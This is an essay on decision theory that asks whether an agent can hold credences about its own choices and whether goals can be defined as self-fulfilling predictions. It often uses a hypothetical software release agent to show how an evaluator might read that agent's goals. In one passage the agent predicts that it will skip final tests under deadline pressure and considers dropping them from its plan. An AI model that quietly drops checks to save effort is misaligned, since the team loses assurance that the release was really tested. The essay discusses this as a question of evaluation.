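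Larger bets can change what the agent does. Suppose a bet costs 30 units and returns 50 if the agent leaves the bug alone. By taking the bet and leaving the bug, the agent gains 20, which is more than the 10 it gives up. A bet that costs 3 and returns 5 has the same odds, but the gain of 2 doesn't make up for the 10. Spohn argues, in Rabinowicz's reconstruction, that whether an agent accepts such a bet depends on the net gain and not on the odds, so no betting rate exists.

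Levi's argument starts from a betting rate of 1. If betting rates are credences, a rational agent must be certain that it will choose one of its best options. By the weak thesis, an option that the agent is certain it won't take isn't available to it. Only the best options would be available, so the advice to choose the best would never rule anything out. Levi would rather give up act credences than accept this.

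Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to bet on an act and perform it without being willing to make the bet alone. He gives the example of a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is happy to swerve and accelerate but won't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent that doubts whether it will get round to the fix would hesitate to pay 0.99 for a bet on it that returns 1. Levi answers that such doubts don't apply to his example, where the agent controls both the bet and the fix and can choose them together. He agrees that an agent considering the bet alone may predict what it will do, because it has stopped deliberating about the fix.

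Levi seems right about his example, but the strong thesis doesn't follow from it. Offering an agent a bet on its own act can change its credence that it will act, which makes the bet a poor measure but doesn't show that the agent has no credence. Rabinowicz grants that an agent has no betting rates for its current options, and concludes that bets cannot always measure credences. Joyce similarly says that act credences are hard to measure, not that they are incoherent.

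Rabinowicz describes a bet that could measure an act credence. The agent agrees to a price without knowing whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it. Suppose its credence that it will fix the bug is 0.7, and the bet pays 1 unit if it does. At a price of 0.7, the agent expects to break even on either side. At 0.6, it expects to gain 0.1 as a buyer but lose 0.1 as a seller, so an agent that judges an offer by its worst expected result refuses. It accepts only a price equal to its credence, and because it has no idea whether it will buy or sell, the bet gives it no reason to fix the bug or to leave it. Rabinowicz admits that agents are rarely this uncertain about what a bet will require of them.

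He also considers bets that people forget as soon as they make them, which are purely hypothetical for humans. An evaluator can approximate such a bet with an AI agent by asking one session what another will do and withholding the answer from the session that acts. Levi could reply that the session making the prediction isn't the one deliberating. Its answer may be a useful forecast, which experiments can check, but it doesn't show what the acting session believes while it deliberates.

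### What use are act credences?

Spohn's simpler argument does not rely on bets. An agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable it thinks that act is, so its credences about its own acts do not affect the choice.

Joyce agrees that act credences drop out when an agent compares the expected utilities of its options. Suppose the release has an 80 per cent chance of shipping on time if the agent fixes the login bug, and a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't. Shipping is worth 30 units, and the fix costs 2 units of effort. The expected utilities are then

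fixing the bug: 0.8 × 30 − 2 = 22

leaving the bug: 0.4 × 30 = 12

Fixing the bug is better by 10 units whether the agent thinks it is 5 or 95 per cent likely to fix it. Joyce adds that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy.

The Monday forecast is different. If the agent has credence p that it will fix the bug, the probability that the release ships is 0.4 + 0.4p. That gives 42 per cent if p is 0.05 and 78 per cent if p is 0.95, and the agent can post 80 per cent only if it is certain it will fix the bug. So an agent that is not allowed to predict its own fixes cannot forecast the release either, at least while it is still deciding whether to fix the bug.

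In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek counts this kind of spillover against the strong thesis. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the thesis bars him from having a credence about where he will go, it also bars him from having one about whether she will worry. A defender of the thesis could ask the release agent for two conditional forecasts instead of an unconditional one, 80 per cent with the fix and 40 per cent without it, and leave the team to judge whether the fix will happen.

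Rabinowicz gives three replies to the claim that act credences are useless. An agent that had good evidence about its choice before it began deliberating still has that evidence, and Spohn hasn't shown that keeping the credence does any harm. A low act credence can also save time, because an agent needn't think long about an unattractive option that it is unlikely to choose.

His third reply limits Joyce's point about expected utility. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities, and Death, who predicts people well, is waiting in the one he will choose. As the man leans towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so the other city looks better. His act credence affects his choice by changing his belief about where Death is. So act credences drop out of the comparison only if the agent learns nothing else about the world from its leanings that bears on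 which option is better.

Levi still calls such credences a useless epiphenomenon, a by-product that does nothing in deliberation. Joyce uses the same word but thinks an agent needs these credences anyway, for two reasons. First, to regard the fix as under its control, the agent must believe that deciding on it will lead to it. Second, the agent's growing confidence about what it will decide helps cause it to act. Liu and Price point out that the first reason requires only a conditional probability, that of the fix given the decision. The second reason is therefore stronger, but it depends on the idea that intentions involve beliefs.

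### Do credences vanish during deliberation?

Hájek also finds it odd that credences should disappear and come back. Suppose that in the afternoon you think there is a 50% chance that you will order red wine with dinner. According to the strong thesis, that credence vanishes when you open the wine list and returns after you order, though you gained no evidence before it vanished. This conflicts with the standard rule that people should revise their credences only in response to evidence. You can also judge, while still deciding, that you are more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to order either than a shot of petrol.

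In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) answer that such gaps are common. They imagine that Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75 per cent, and nobody has a better number yet. But the diner with the wine list, unlike Marple, has no new evidence, so the comparison doesn't fully meet Hájek's objection.

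Their deeper answer relies on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the weather, not into your own mind. Similarly, when asked what you are going to do now, you normally consider what is worth doing. Liu and Price give the example of a guesthouse owner who asks whether you will have toast this morning and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. Saying yes about this morning places an order she can charge you for, while saying yes about tomorrow is only a guess. If she also asks whether you expect to order toast this morning, you have no separate guess to give her, because you answer both questions about this morning by deciding.

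This account works well for a person speaking for herself, but it is less clear how it applies to a system with separate parts. Liu and Price imagine a man whose phone predicts his choices from his past purchases and restaurant bookings. The phone has a credence about what he will do while he is deciding. They say that whether the man and the phone together count as one agent depends on how we use the word, though they sympathise with the view that the phone isn't part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for his decision. A release agent could easily contain a predictor like this, and an evaluator would then need to know whether the predictor or the component that chooses the fixes wrote "I will fix the login bug".

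In *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), the published reply to Hájek, Vavova discusses a harder case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, but she has kept only about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. In a variant, she would certainly train, but places in the race are assigned by lottery and she has a 30 per cent chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both cases. Vavova argues that the runner shouldn't treat them alike, because keeping up her training is up to her and winning the lottery isn't. If she regards her resolve as a lottery, she makes a factual mistake and may bring about the failure she predicts.

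Vavova concludes only that deliberation complicates prediction, not that it crowds it out. Someone who knows how hard it is to quit smoking should use that knowledge to plan the attempt, for instance by finding support and avoiding a stressful month. This seems sensible for the person who has to decide, but an evaluator's position is closer to the bookmaker's. If the release agent has completed only three of the last ten fixes it announced, the team shouldn't count on the next one merely because the agent is sincere.

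### How much of the dispute is about words?

Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about what to call a belief. They compare Joyce with Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined credences through people's choices among gambles. Liu and Price picture the gambles as a bank of switches, which the agent sets on or off in a pattern that reveals its credences. A gamble on how the agent will set one switch only attaches a prize to that setting, so Ramsey's system gives the agent no credences about its current choices. For Ramsey, a current choice is something the agent can make true or false rather than something it has to find out.

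Joyce treats a deliberating agent's prediction of its own action as a special, self-fulfilling kind of belief. He holds that the agent can legitimately ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do, because its decision will supply better evidence. Ramsey would call this belief an intention, but he and Joyce agree about how it arises. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is also mostly about wording, since Levi never denied that agents form intentions.

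An evaluator's claim that "the agent believes it will do A" can therefore be true in Joyce's sense and false in Ramsey's, so it is better to say where the belief came from. The dispute is only partly about words, because it also concerns whether an agent may use a prediction of its own conduct as a reason while deciding, and the answer affects what the agent should do.

### Certain, but still up to you

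Hieronymi thinks people combine prediction and decision all the time, and she argues against the idea, inherited from Kant, that they must switch between a predictor's standpoint and an agent's. For example, the student with the chip might set off early because she expects the scientists to make her walk anyway and is tired of waiting.

Her main argument is that imperviousness makes a decision pointless, while certainty alone does not. An outcome is impervious to you if none of your decisions can affect it. Suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal, and nothing you do will change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in deciding whether to have the illness. Now suppose you are certain that you will accept a job offer. You still have to decide, because you will take the job only if you choose to.

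One might object that you are certain about the job only because you have already decided. In reply, Hieronymi imagines a close friend who is sure that you will adopt a child. You trust her judgement and become sure too. But you don't yet see the reasons for adopting as she expects you to, so you haven't decided. As you come to see them that way, your trust in her prediction should only grow.

If this case is possible, the weak thesis is false even in Levi's version, because you can be certain of your choice before you make it. Levi could insist that you aren't choosing unless refusing remains a serious possibility for you. Against this, Hieronymi holds that a decision requires two possible answers, yes and no, but you needn't seriously imagine giving the one you reject. When you work out whether twice two is four, you rule out "no" without imagining a world in which twice two isn't four.

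Suppose a developer tells the release agent that it fixed this login bug in all of a thousand test runs. The agent could reasonably be certain that it will fix the bug again and still have to decide whether to fix it. So an evaluator who sees a prediction of 100 per cent should not conclude that the agent has already decided.

### Using a prediction of your own failings

In Hieronymi's happy cases, people predict that they will do what they think they should. Problems arise when they expect to do something else. Hieronymi discusses several examples from Stephen White's *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2025). In one, you would like to ring your mother on Mother's Day, but your past calls suggest that you will say something cruel. According to White, you should arguably email her instead. The prediction is a legitimate premise here, because it helps you avoid hurting her.

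White's Pierre uses a similar prediction badly, though the prediction may be accurate. A friend has told him an embarrassing secret, and Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that he will almost certainly give it away eventually, so he may as well tell it now, while it would impress the popular crowd. In another version, Pierre tells the secret now because he expects that he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend much more damage. White accepts that this reason could justify telling it.

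White explains the difference with a rule against opportunism, under which people may not use their expected wrongdoing or weakness to gain benefits they would have to give up if they were better or stronger-willed. Hieronymi similarly holds that when you plan around a decision you expect to make badly, the reasons you would want to act on if you could rely on yourself should still constrain your plan.

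The release agent might learn from its logs that it tends to skip the final tests when a deadline is close. It could then ask a colleague to run them on Thursday, or it could drop them from Monday's plan to save effort, reasoning that it will skip them anyway. Both responses start from the same accurate prediction, but asking the colleague suggests that the agent still cares whether someone tests the release, while dropping the tests suggests that it doesn't care much. So an evaluator can learn something about an agent's goals from how it uses a prediction of its own failings.

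### What settled the statement?

When an agent says "I will do A", an evaluator should ask whether the agent based that statement on evidence about what it will do or on reasons for doing A. One way to find out is to change the evidence and the reasons separately.

Suppose the evaluator shows the release agent an accurate record showing that it completed only three of its last ten announced fixes. If "I will fix the login bug" was a prediction, the agent should become less confident that it will fix the bug. If it was a decision, the agent may also become less confident, but it can keep the decision and make success more likely, perhaps by starting earlier or setting a reminder.

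The evaluator could instead tell the agent that the login bug no longer affects the release. An agent that had decided to fix the bug for the release should drop that plan. But an agent that had only predicted it would fix the bug may also withdraw its prediction, because it expects to lose interest in the bug. Hieronymi notes that a friend who predicts your choices well does so by working out which reasons will persuade you. Changing the agent's reasons is therefore a weaker test than showing it a poor record.

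The agent's behavior after a failure is also evidence of how it treated its statement. If it has not fixed the bug by Tuesday night and only lowers its estimate for next time, it treated the statement as a prediction. If it works on the fix on Wednesday without a new request, or explains why it gave up, it probably treated the statement as a commitment.

Sometimes an agent's prediction of its own action rests on neither evidence about what it will do nor reasons for doing it. A language model may write "I will now fix the login bug" simply because coding transcripts often contain such sentences just before a fix. The sentence may still predict the agent's next action well, but it is weak evidence of a decision unless the agent's later behaviour responds to reasons for and against the fix. Even if it does, the evaluator has found only an intention to fix the bug and still doesn't know why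 the agent formed it. The agent may have wanted to get the release out, or it may have formed the intention only because the team's lead asked for the fix.

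## Can goals be defined as predictions that an agent makes true?

People usually explain why the release agent intends to fix the login bug by naming a goal, such as getting the release out, and they treat that goal as separate from the agent's beliefs. Several theories instead hold that a goal is a kind of prediction, one that comes true because the agent acts on it. If these theories are right, an evaluator who knew all of an agent's predictions might be able to infer its goals from them.

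### Acting to remove a prediction error

The best-known theory of this kind is active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of the brain. It belongs to a family of views that philosophers call predictive processing, on which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts to keep the errors small. According to Dewhurst's *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, the brain can reduce an error either by revising the prediction to fit the input or by acting on the world so that the input fits the prediction.

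Suppose your hand is in your lap and your brain wrongly predicts the feeling of a cup between your fingers. Your brain can drop the prediction, as it would a mistaken guess about the weather, or your arm can reach for the cup and make the prediction true. In the second case, the prediction leads to the action, as people usually think a desire does.

A designer could give the release agent a goal in the same way, by fixing at 95 per cent its credence that the release will ship. Suppose the bug list and what the agent expects to do that week imply only 60 per cent. An ordinary forecaster would lower its forecast to 60. This agent can't lower its credence, so it changes its expectations about its own actions, which are the easiest to change. It comes to expect to fix more bugs, its tools carry out those fixes, and the real chance of shipping rises towards 95 per cent.

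Dewhurst quotes a 2011 paper in which Friston and colleagues write that active inference "does not invoke any 'desired consequences'". The philosopher Jakob Hohwy similarly holds that reducing prediction error, rather than what the agent wants, drives action. But Dewhurst also describes a milder reading of active inference, in which desires exist but are a special sort of prediction, one that both describes an outcome and prompts the system to bring it about.

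Even on the milder reading, most predictions aren't goals. The release agent may be 99 per cent sure that the office will be closed on Sunday, yet do nothing to keep it closed. Because high credence isn't enough, the evaluator also has to know the prediction's direction of fit, that is, whether the agent would revise the prediction or act to make it true. Active inference needs this distinction as much as any older theory does.

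The theory also requires a system to perceive the effects of its actions. In 2023, *Predictive Minds* classified language models as atypical active inference agents because they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. An agent that submits a fix and then reads the test results has at least a simple loop of this kind.

### Expecting to win a race

The AI researcher Richard Ngo tests the idea on a runner who might train for a race. In *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (Ngo, 2026), she starts with these credences:

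| Credence | At first | After she raises her credence in winning |
|---|---|---|
| She wins if she trains | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| She wins if she doesn't train | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| She wins | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| She trains | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If t is her credence that she will train, her credence that she will win has to be

0.36t + 0.04(1 − t) = 0.04 + 0.32t

With t at 0.25, her credence in winning is 0.12. She then adopts winning as a goal by fixing that credence at 0.28. If the two conditional credences stay the same, t must rise to 0.75. Ngo treats the credence in training as self-fulfilling, so adopting the goal makes her more likely to train.

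Ngo has two objections to this method. The first is that someone who wants to win, and has no reason not to train, should simply train. A 75 per cent chance of training is arbitrary. Ngo attributes it to the runner's initial credence in training, but the equation suggests that it comes from the target, because t depends only on the target when the conditional credences are fixed. A target of 0.20 would have given her a 50 per cent chance of training, whatever she had expected before. On either explanation, the chance of training doesn't reflect how much she wants to win.

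The other objection concerns ambitious goals. Training can't raise her chance of winning above 0.36, so if she fixes her credence at 0.5, no action would make her beliefs consistent. She would have to change some other belief, for example by deciding that training works better than it does or that her rivals are slow this year, and the error could spread to whatever she infers from that. A release agent with its credence fixed at 95 per cent would have the same problem in a week when its best efforts could raise the chance to only 80 per cent, and it might conclude that the remaining bugs are harmless.

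I think both objections succeed against a fixed credence. But Ngo says he is unsure about the full theory of active inference, which may include ideas that the race example leaves out.

### Drives and anchors

Ngo's alternative is the belief web, an informal model in which each of an agent's beliefs needs to be consistent with its neighbours but not with everything else the agent believes. A drive pushes a credence upwards rather than fixing it. Evidence holds other credences in place through forces that Ngo calls anchors. The web settles where the drives and anchors balance.

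In the race example, evidence about past races constrains the runner's two conditional credences. Very little constrains her credence in training, since any value she gives it will be self-fulfilling. A drive that raises her credence in winning will therefore do so mostly by raising her credence in training, possibly all the way to 1.

Ngo gives no equations for this, but a simple model shows why the strength of the drive matters. Suppose the evidence pulls her credence in winning after training back towards 0.36 like a spring, with a force equal to the spring's stiffness times the credence's distance from 0.36. If the drive's force is a tenth of the stiffness, that credence settles at 0.46, which is wishful thinking. If it is a hundredth, the credence settles at 0.37. Her credence in training goes to 1 in both cases because nothing pulls it back. A weak enough drive therefore gets her to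 train while hardly distorting her other beliefs.

Ngo therefore defines a fully rational agent as the limit in which drives become vanishingly small compared with the influence of evidence, an idea he credits to the researcher Davidad. The agent's choices in that limit might then define its utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome. The drives would all have to shrink by the same proportion. If the release agent has one drive towards shipping and another towards sparing the team late evenings, halving both should not change its choice, but halving only one could reverse it.

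Real agents would be some way from the limit. Ngo thinks drives then affect every belief a little, so goals and pure beliefs differ only in degree. A person's belief that "I'll finish my dissertation soon" is a goal to the extent that her credence in it responds to more basic drives, such as those behind "I will feel pleasure tomorrow". An evaluator could test for this by altering the drives and observing which credences change, but nobody has a list of a trained agent's drives.

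The model can explain some behaviour that an evaluator could easily misread. If an agent's actions come from self-predictions, it can judge an action best and still not take it, because it expects to follow an old habit. Ngo uses this to explain procrastination, and also why a former alcoholic might invest so much in an identity as a sober person, which supports the prediction that he won't drink. An agent's failure to pursue an outcome would then be weaker evidence that it lacks the goal than it appears.

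Ngo also acknowledges that a belief web can get stuck. A runner who is sure she won't train is in a stable position, and if the drive isn't strong enough to move her out of it, she may never reach the better one.

### FixDT keeps goals separate

In an earlier proposal, fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), an agent surveys all the stable positions and chooses the best. Demski (2023) describes it in *FixDT* and credits the name to Scott Garrabrant and the ideas to Garrabrant and several others.

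Demski starts from stories in which magic works only for people who believe in it, like the railway platform in Harry Potter that passengers reach by walking at a wall. An agent that starts with a fixed probability of getting through will succeed only if that probability happens to be high enough. FixDT therefore starts with a belief map, b, which takes any set of probabilities p that the agent might adopt and gives the probabilities that would hold if it adopted them. The function f for the release team was a belief map for a single event.

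The agent then has to satisfy the epistemic constraint that b(p) = p, so that its beliefs aren't self-refuting. It also has to satisfy the instrumental constraint that p has the highest expected utility of all the fixed points.

For the release team, the fixed points were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If a shipped release is worth 30 units to the agent and a missed one is worth nothing, the expected utilities of these fixed points are 3, 15 and 27, so the agent adopts 0.9. An agent that would benefit from a missed release adopts 0.1, and both agents' forecasts are accurate.

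FixDT can treat ordinary actions the same way. Demski imagines a robot whose motor turns on whenever the robot's credence that it will turn on exceeds three quarters. The robot can then be certain that the motor will turn on, or certain that it won't, and be right in either case. It needs no separate list of actions, because an action is just a part of the world that responds to the robot's probabilities. Demski compares a typist's fingers, which go where she expects, with a general's troops.

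So FixDT treats actions as predictions but does not do the same for goals. The utility function that ranks 0.9 above 0.1 is not part of the belief map, so an evaluator who knew the whole map would still not know which fixed point the agent would choose.

### Why an agent may never find out what it controls

Demski wants an agent that can discover for itself which parts of the world respond to its beliefs, whereas a robot has little to learn if its designers told it how its motor works. He is pessimistic that an agent can make this discovery, but his argument is informal.

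Suppose the release agent is unsure which of two maps is correct. One is the true map. The other, a false one, always puts the release's real chance halfway between the forecast and 0.1. The agent averages the two, weighting each by its confidence in that map. If the false map has more than about 14 per cent of the weight, the average has only one fixed point, at 0.1.

The agent then has to post 10 per cent every Monday, and the release ships about one week in ten. The true map and the false one give the same chance of shipping at that forecast, so the agent could go on for years without learning that 90 per cent would have been equally accurate. By assumption the agent values shipping, but an observer who saw it repeatedly forecast failure, and saw the release usually fail, might reasonably suspect that it wants the release to fail.

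Evidence helps more with attracting fixed points than with repelling ones. If the agent posts 88 per cent, the true chance is about 89 per cent, so over many weeks the results favour hypotheses that move the forecast towards 90 per cent. Near the repelling point at 50 per cent, the results move the forecast away from that point. Demski suggests that an agent could perhaps learn the attracting points, but warns that these may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful.

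A reader who reviewed the post is more hopeful. The reviewer describes an agent that watches two systems, one that it controls and one that behaves like a fair coin, without knowing which is which. If the controllable system amplifies the agent's expectations, so that a position expected with 60 per cent confidence has a 79 per cent chance of occurring, the two records will diverge and the agent can learn which system it controls. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with settling for attracting fixed points. That seems fair for a motor, whose response the designers can choose, but a software team's reaction to a forecast is harder to redesign.

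Demski also considers borrowing active inference's bias towards success. The motor could shift the agent's probabilities towards better outcomes before acting on them, which would make good actions easier to learn. But the motor would then need its own way to rank outcomes, and in the extreme case it would make the whole decision. An evaluator who examined only the part of such a system that makes predictions would miss the system's goal.

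The bias could instead go into the forecasts. Demski imagines a news network that finds bank runs are about 5 per cent more common than it forecasts. The network fears that raising its forecasts to correct the error will cause even more bank runs, so its executives tell reporters to cut their honest forecasts by 10 per cent. Viewers who notice can reverse the cut, and Demski doubts that the published numbers are still probabilities in any useful sense.

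Demski thinks the best remedy may be to force the agent to try things. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict a reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects to get, the agent has to test the recommendations repeatedly, and may go on rejecting them only if the rewards fall well short of the predictions. A hypothesis that predicted more releases from a forecast of 90 per cent would therefore be tested. Demski has no specific proposal for combining this rule with FixDT, and the two are in tension because the agent would have to post a forecast while believing that posting it would make it false.

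### Taking $5 instead of $10

An agent can trap itself even when the outside world doesn't react to its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. It cares only about money and knows its own source code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

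One would expect the agent to end up with $10, but it would take the $5 if it found a proof of the statement P: "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing." If such a proof existed, the agent would find it, given enough time. Taking the $5 would make the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would guarantee that P is true.

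By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, if one can prove that a proof of P would guarantee that P is true, one can prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the $5. Its reason for rejecting the better option is circular, because it can prove the claim it relies on only because it rejects that option.

The result depends on how the agent searches for proofs. An agent that looks for short proofs first, and takes whichever note they show to be better, gets the $10 in this simple case. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is fragile, because the legitimate proofs get longer as the environment becomes harder to predict, while the misleading ones stay short.

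Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating the expected value conditional on taking it requires dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty about its own behaviour makes the calculation possible but may give a silly answer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. If the agent supposes that it takes that action, it must also suppose that it is damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. Its evaluation then depends on what usually causes the action, which is irrelevant to whether the action is a good idea.

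Random trials can correct some of these errors, as long as the agent can't predict when a trial is coming. But what the agent learns from doing something at random may not hold for doing it as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unnoticed or unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an applicant who was generally willing to steal.

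The agent that takes the $5 every time still prefers more money, but it reasons wrongly about its own choice. An observer would probably conclude that it prefers less money or dislikes $10 notes. That inference assumes the agent knows what would happen if it took the $10, which few observers would think to question. To check, an evaluator could ask the agent which note a different program should take. The agent can answer without predicting its own behaviour, so if it values money, it should recommend the $10.

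Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to lose money like this. They use the example to show how poorly people understand what it means to work out the consequences of an action one won't take. Ngo cites the problem as a reason to do without FixDT's search for the best fixed point. But belief webs also seem to evaluate an action by assuming that the agent takes it, and Ngo leaves open whether belief webs can avoid the same errors.

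### Likely outcomes that depend on the agent

*A Case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) defines goals using only predictions, without a utility function. An action is a belief, such as "I grab that glass of water", that becomes more likely to be true when the agent holds it. A goal is a belief, such as "I will be hydrated", that the agent considers probable and whose truth depends on the agent's actions. "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and "I will freeze" isn't one because the agent doesn't consider it probable.

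This definition of an action is too broad, because "I will be hydrated" also becomes more likely when the agent believes it. An appendix narrows the definition to the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that contains everything the agent has learned about its actuator, the part that turns its beliefs into movement. This excludes the agent's expectation of being hydrated, which adds no information about what its hand will do once you know whether it expects to drink. For the release agent, "I will submit the login fix" would be an action, and "the release will ship" would be one of its consequences.

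Of these proposals, this one gives an evaluator the most direct procedure. If the agent predicts an 80 per cent chance of shipping with its fixes and a 40 per cent chance without them, and it expects to make the fixes, then shipping is a goal.

The post admits that the definition omits goals that an agent thinks it is unlikely to achieve. Most Olympic medallists presumably didn't expect a medal when they took up their sport. Similarly, suppose the release is in such bad shape that a week of fixes would raise its chance of shipping from 5 to 30 per cent. An agent that worked on the fixes all week, and changed its methods whenever one failed, would not have shipping as a goal under this definition, though it is hard to think of better behavioural evidence that it had that goal.

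The post's suggested repair is a strong bias in favour of a belief such as "I will win an Olympic medal", so that beliefs about diet and exercise have to adapt to it. This bias is very close to one of Ngo's drives. The repair may well be right, but then likely outcomes and their dependence on the agent are no longer enough to define a goal.

The definition also counts too many things as goals. In the same bad week, the agent gives the release a 70 per cent chance of slipping, and this probability depends on its actions, because without them it would be 95 per cent. Read literally, the definition would make a missed release the agent's goal. *An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents* avoids this by adding that a goal is likely only if the agent acts to make it happen. But acting to make something happen already means having it as a goal, so the added condition assumes what the definition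 was supposed to explain.

Weakness of will raises a similar problem. Someone may expect to stay in bed and miss her train without having that as a goal, even though the outcome is likely and depends on her. *On Decision-Prediction Fixed Points* suggests that predicting and deciding are equivalent for an agent that models itself well enough, and that weakness of will is a failure to predict oneself. A commenter replies that people can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. That seems right to me, at least for people, because better self-knowledge might make the woman more certain that she will miss the train without making her want to miss it.

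### Which prediction is the goal?

Suppose an evaluator could read every credence in the release agent, and the agent gave a 90 per cent chance to each of three outcomes: the release ships, customers get the new search feature, and the team's lead is pleased. All three depend on the agent's fixes, so all three are goals by the 2026 definition. FixDT is compatible with a utility function that values any one of them. In active inference or a belief web, the goal is the outcome whose credence the agent protects or a drive pushes up, but the evaluator can't tell which outcome that is from three equal credences.

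These theories therefore mostly restate the evaluator's question. Instead of asking what an agent wants, the evaluator has to ask which credence resists evidence, which utility function picks the fixed point, or where the drives act. This could help researchers who can inspect a system's internals by giving them something more specific to look for, although they don't yet have a way to recognise it.

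An agent may make its predictions come true without having them as goals. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* argues that a predictive model's outputs may increasingly make the world match its beliefs as they feed back into its training, and that this need not mean the model wants anything. Training could favour computations that reduce prediction error by influencing the world, without the model having any intentions. If the release agent's forecasts tend to come true for that reason, the evaluator should expect the pattern to continue, but should not assume that the agent would look for another way to bring about the outcome if its forecasts stopped doing so.

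To find out, the evaluator has to test the agent in situations where the outcomes don't all occur together. The team could move the search feature to a later release and see whether the agent still works on Friday's. It could also see whether the agent keeps working while the lead is on holiday. If the agent keeps working on the release through both changes, and tries new methods when the old ones fail, shipping becomes the most plausible of the three goals. If it stops, the evaluator still has to rule out that it wants the release as much as before but now believes, perhaps wrongly, that it can't affect whether the release happens.

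## Can choices separate what an agent believes from what it wants?

An agent's choices depend on both its beliefs and its values, and decision theorists have long asked whether someone who sees only the choices can separate the two. Telling whether an agent has stopped wanting a release or only stopped believing that it can help is one case of this problem.

### Reading a belief off a bet

Treating betting rates as credences goes back to Bruno de Finetti, among others, who defended it in 1937. Suppose the release agent has read-only access to the code, so that it can't affect the release, and will stake up to 0.8 units of computing time on a bet that returns 1 unit if the release ships. Its credence that the release will ship would then be 0.8. In 1954 Leonard Savage generalised the method. He listed axioms of consistent choice and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising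 expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

The method assumes that a unit is worth the same to the agent whichever event occurs. If it isn't, the agent has state-dependent utility. For example, the release agent might need computing time mainly to monitor a new version, and so have little use for that time if the release slips. Two quite different explanations then fit its bets.

| | Release ships | Release slips |
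|---|---|---|
| First account: credence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First account: value of a unit | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second account: credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second account: value of a unit | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Only the products affect the agent's choices, so both accounts predict the price of 0.8 and make the same predictions for every other bet. An evaluator could defend any credence strictly between 0 and 1 by adjusting the values to match.

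The resulting error can be large. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) imagines a woman whose paralysed husband may recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. On the usual reading, she thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. But if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well, the same indifference means she gives him a 10 per cent chance.

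Savage's axioms detect some cases in which the value of money depends on the outcome being bet on. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. If her death would make him more cautious about money, changing the stakes of his bets on the operation could reverse which outcome he seems to think more likely, which would violate an axiom. If her death would instead halve the value of every sum to him, his bets would violate none of the axioms.

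An evaluator can't separate an agent's beliefs from its wants just by choosing a sensible unit of payment. Suppose a credit buys an hour of computing if the release ships and half an hour if it slips. An agent that is indifferent between winning a credit if the release ships and winning one if it slips seems to give shipping a probability of one half. If the evaluator pays in hours, the same agent seems to give it one third, because an hour costs two credits if the release slips. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes a similar case with two currencies, taken from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane.

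The economist Robert Aumann raised the objection in letters to Savage. According to Tsakas, Savage replied that the problem was serious but he was willing to live with it until something better came along.

An agent's bets are even weaker evidence of its goals than of its beliefs. Suppose the agent values having the release ship at 5 units, whatever it wins from betting. If it can't affect whether the release ships, this adds the same amount to the expected value of every bet, so the agent chooses exactly as it would if it didn't care about the release.

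### Bets on an outcome the agent can change

Now suppose the team restores the agent's access to the code. The release has a 30 per cent chance of shipping if the agent leaves it alone and an 80 per cent chance if the agent works on it, but the agent loses 0.2 units by doing the work. Decision theorists call this moral hazard, because the agent can affect how likely the event it bets on is. They take the term from insurance, where a generous fire policy may make a homeowner careless, or even tempt him to burn the house down.

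If the agent has no other interest in the release, it will work only when a bet makes the work worthwhile.

| Payout if the release ships | Worth of the bet without work | Worth of the bet with work | Most the agent will pay | Price divided by payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.78 |

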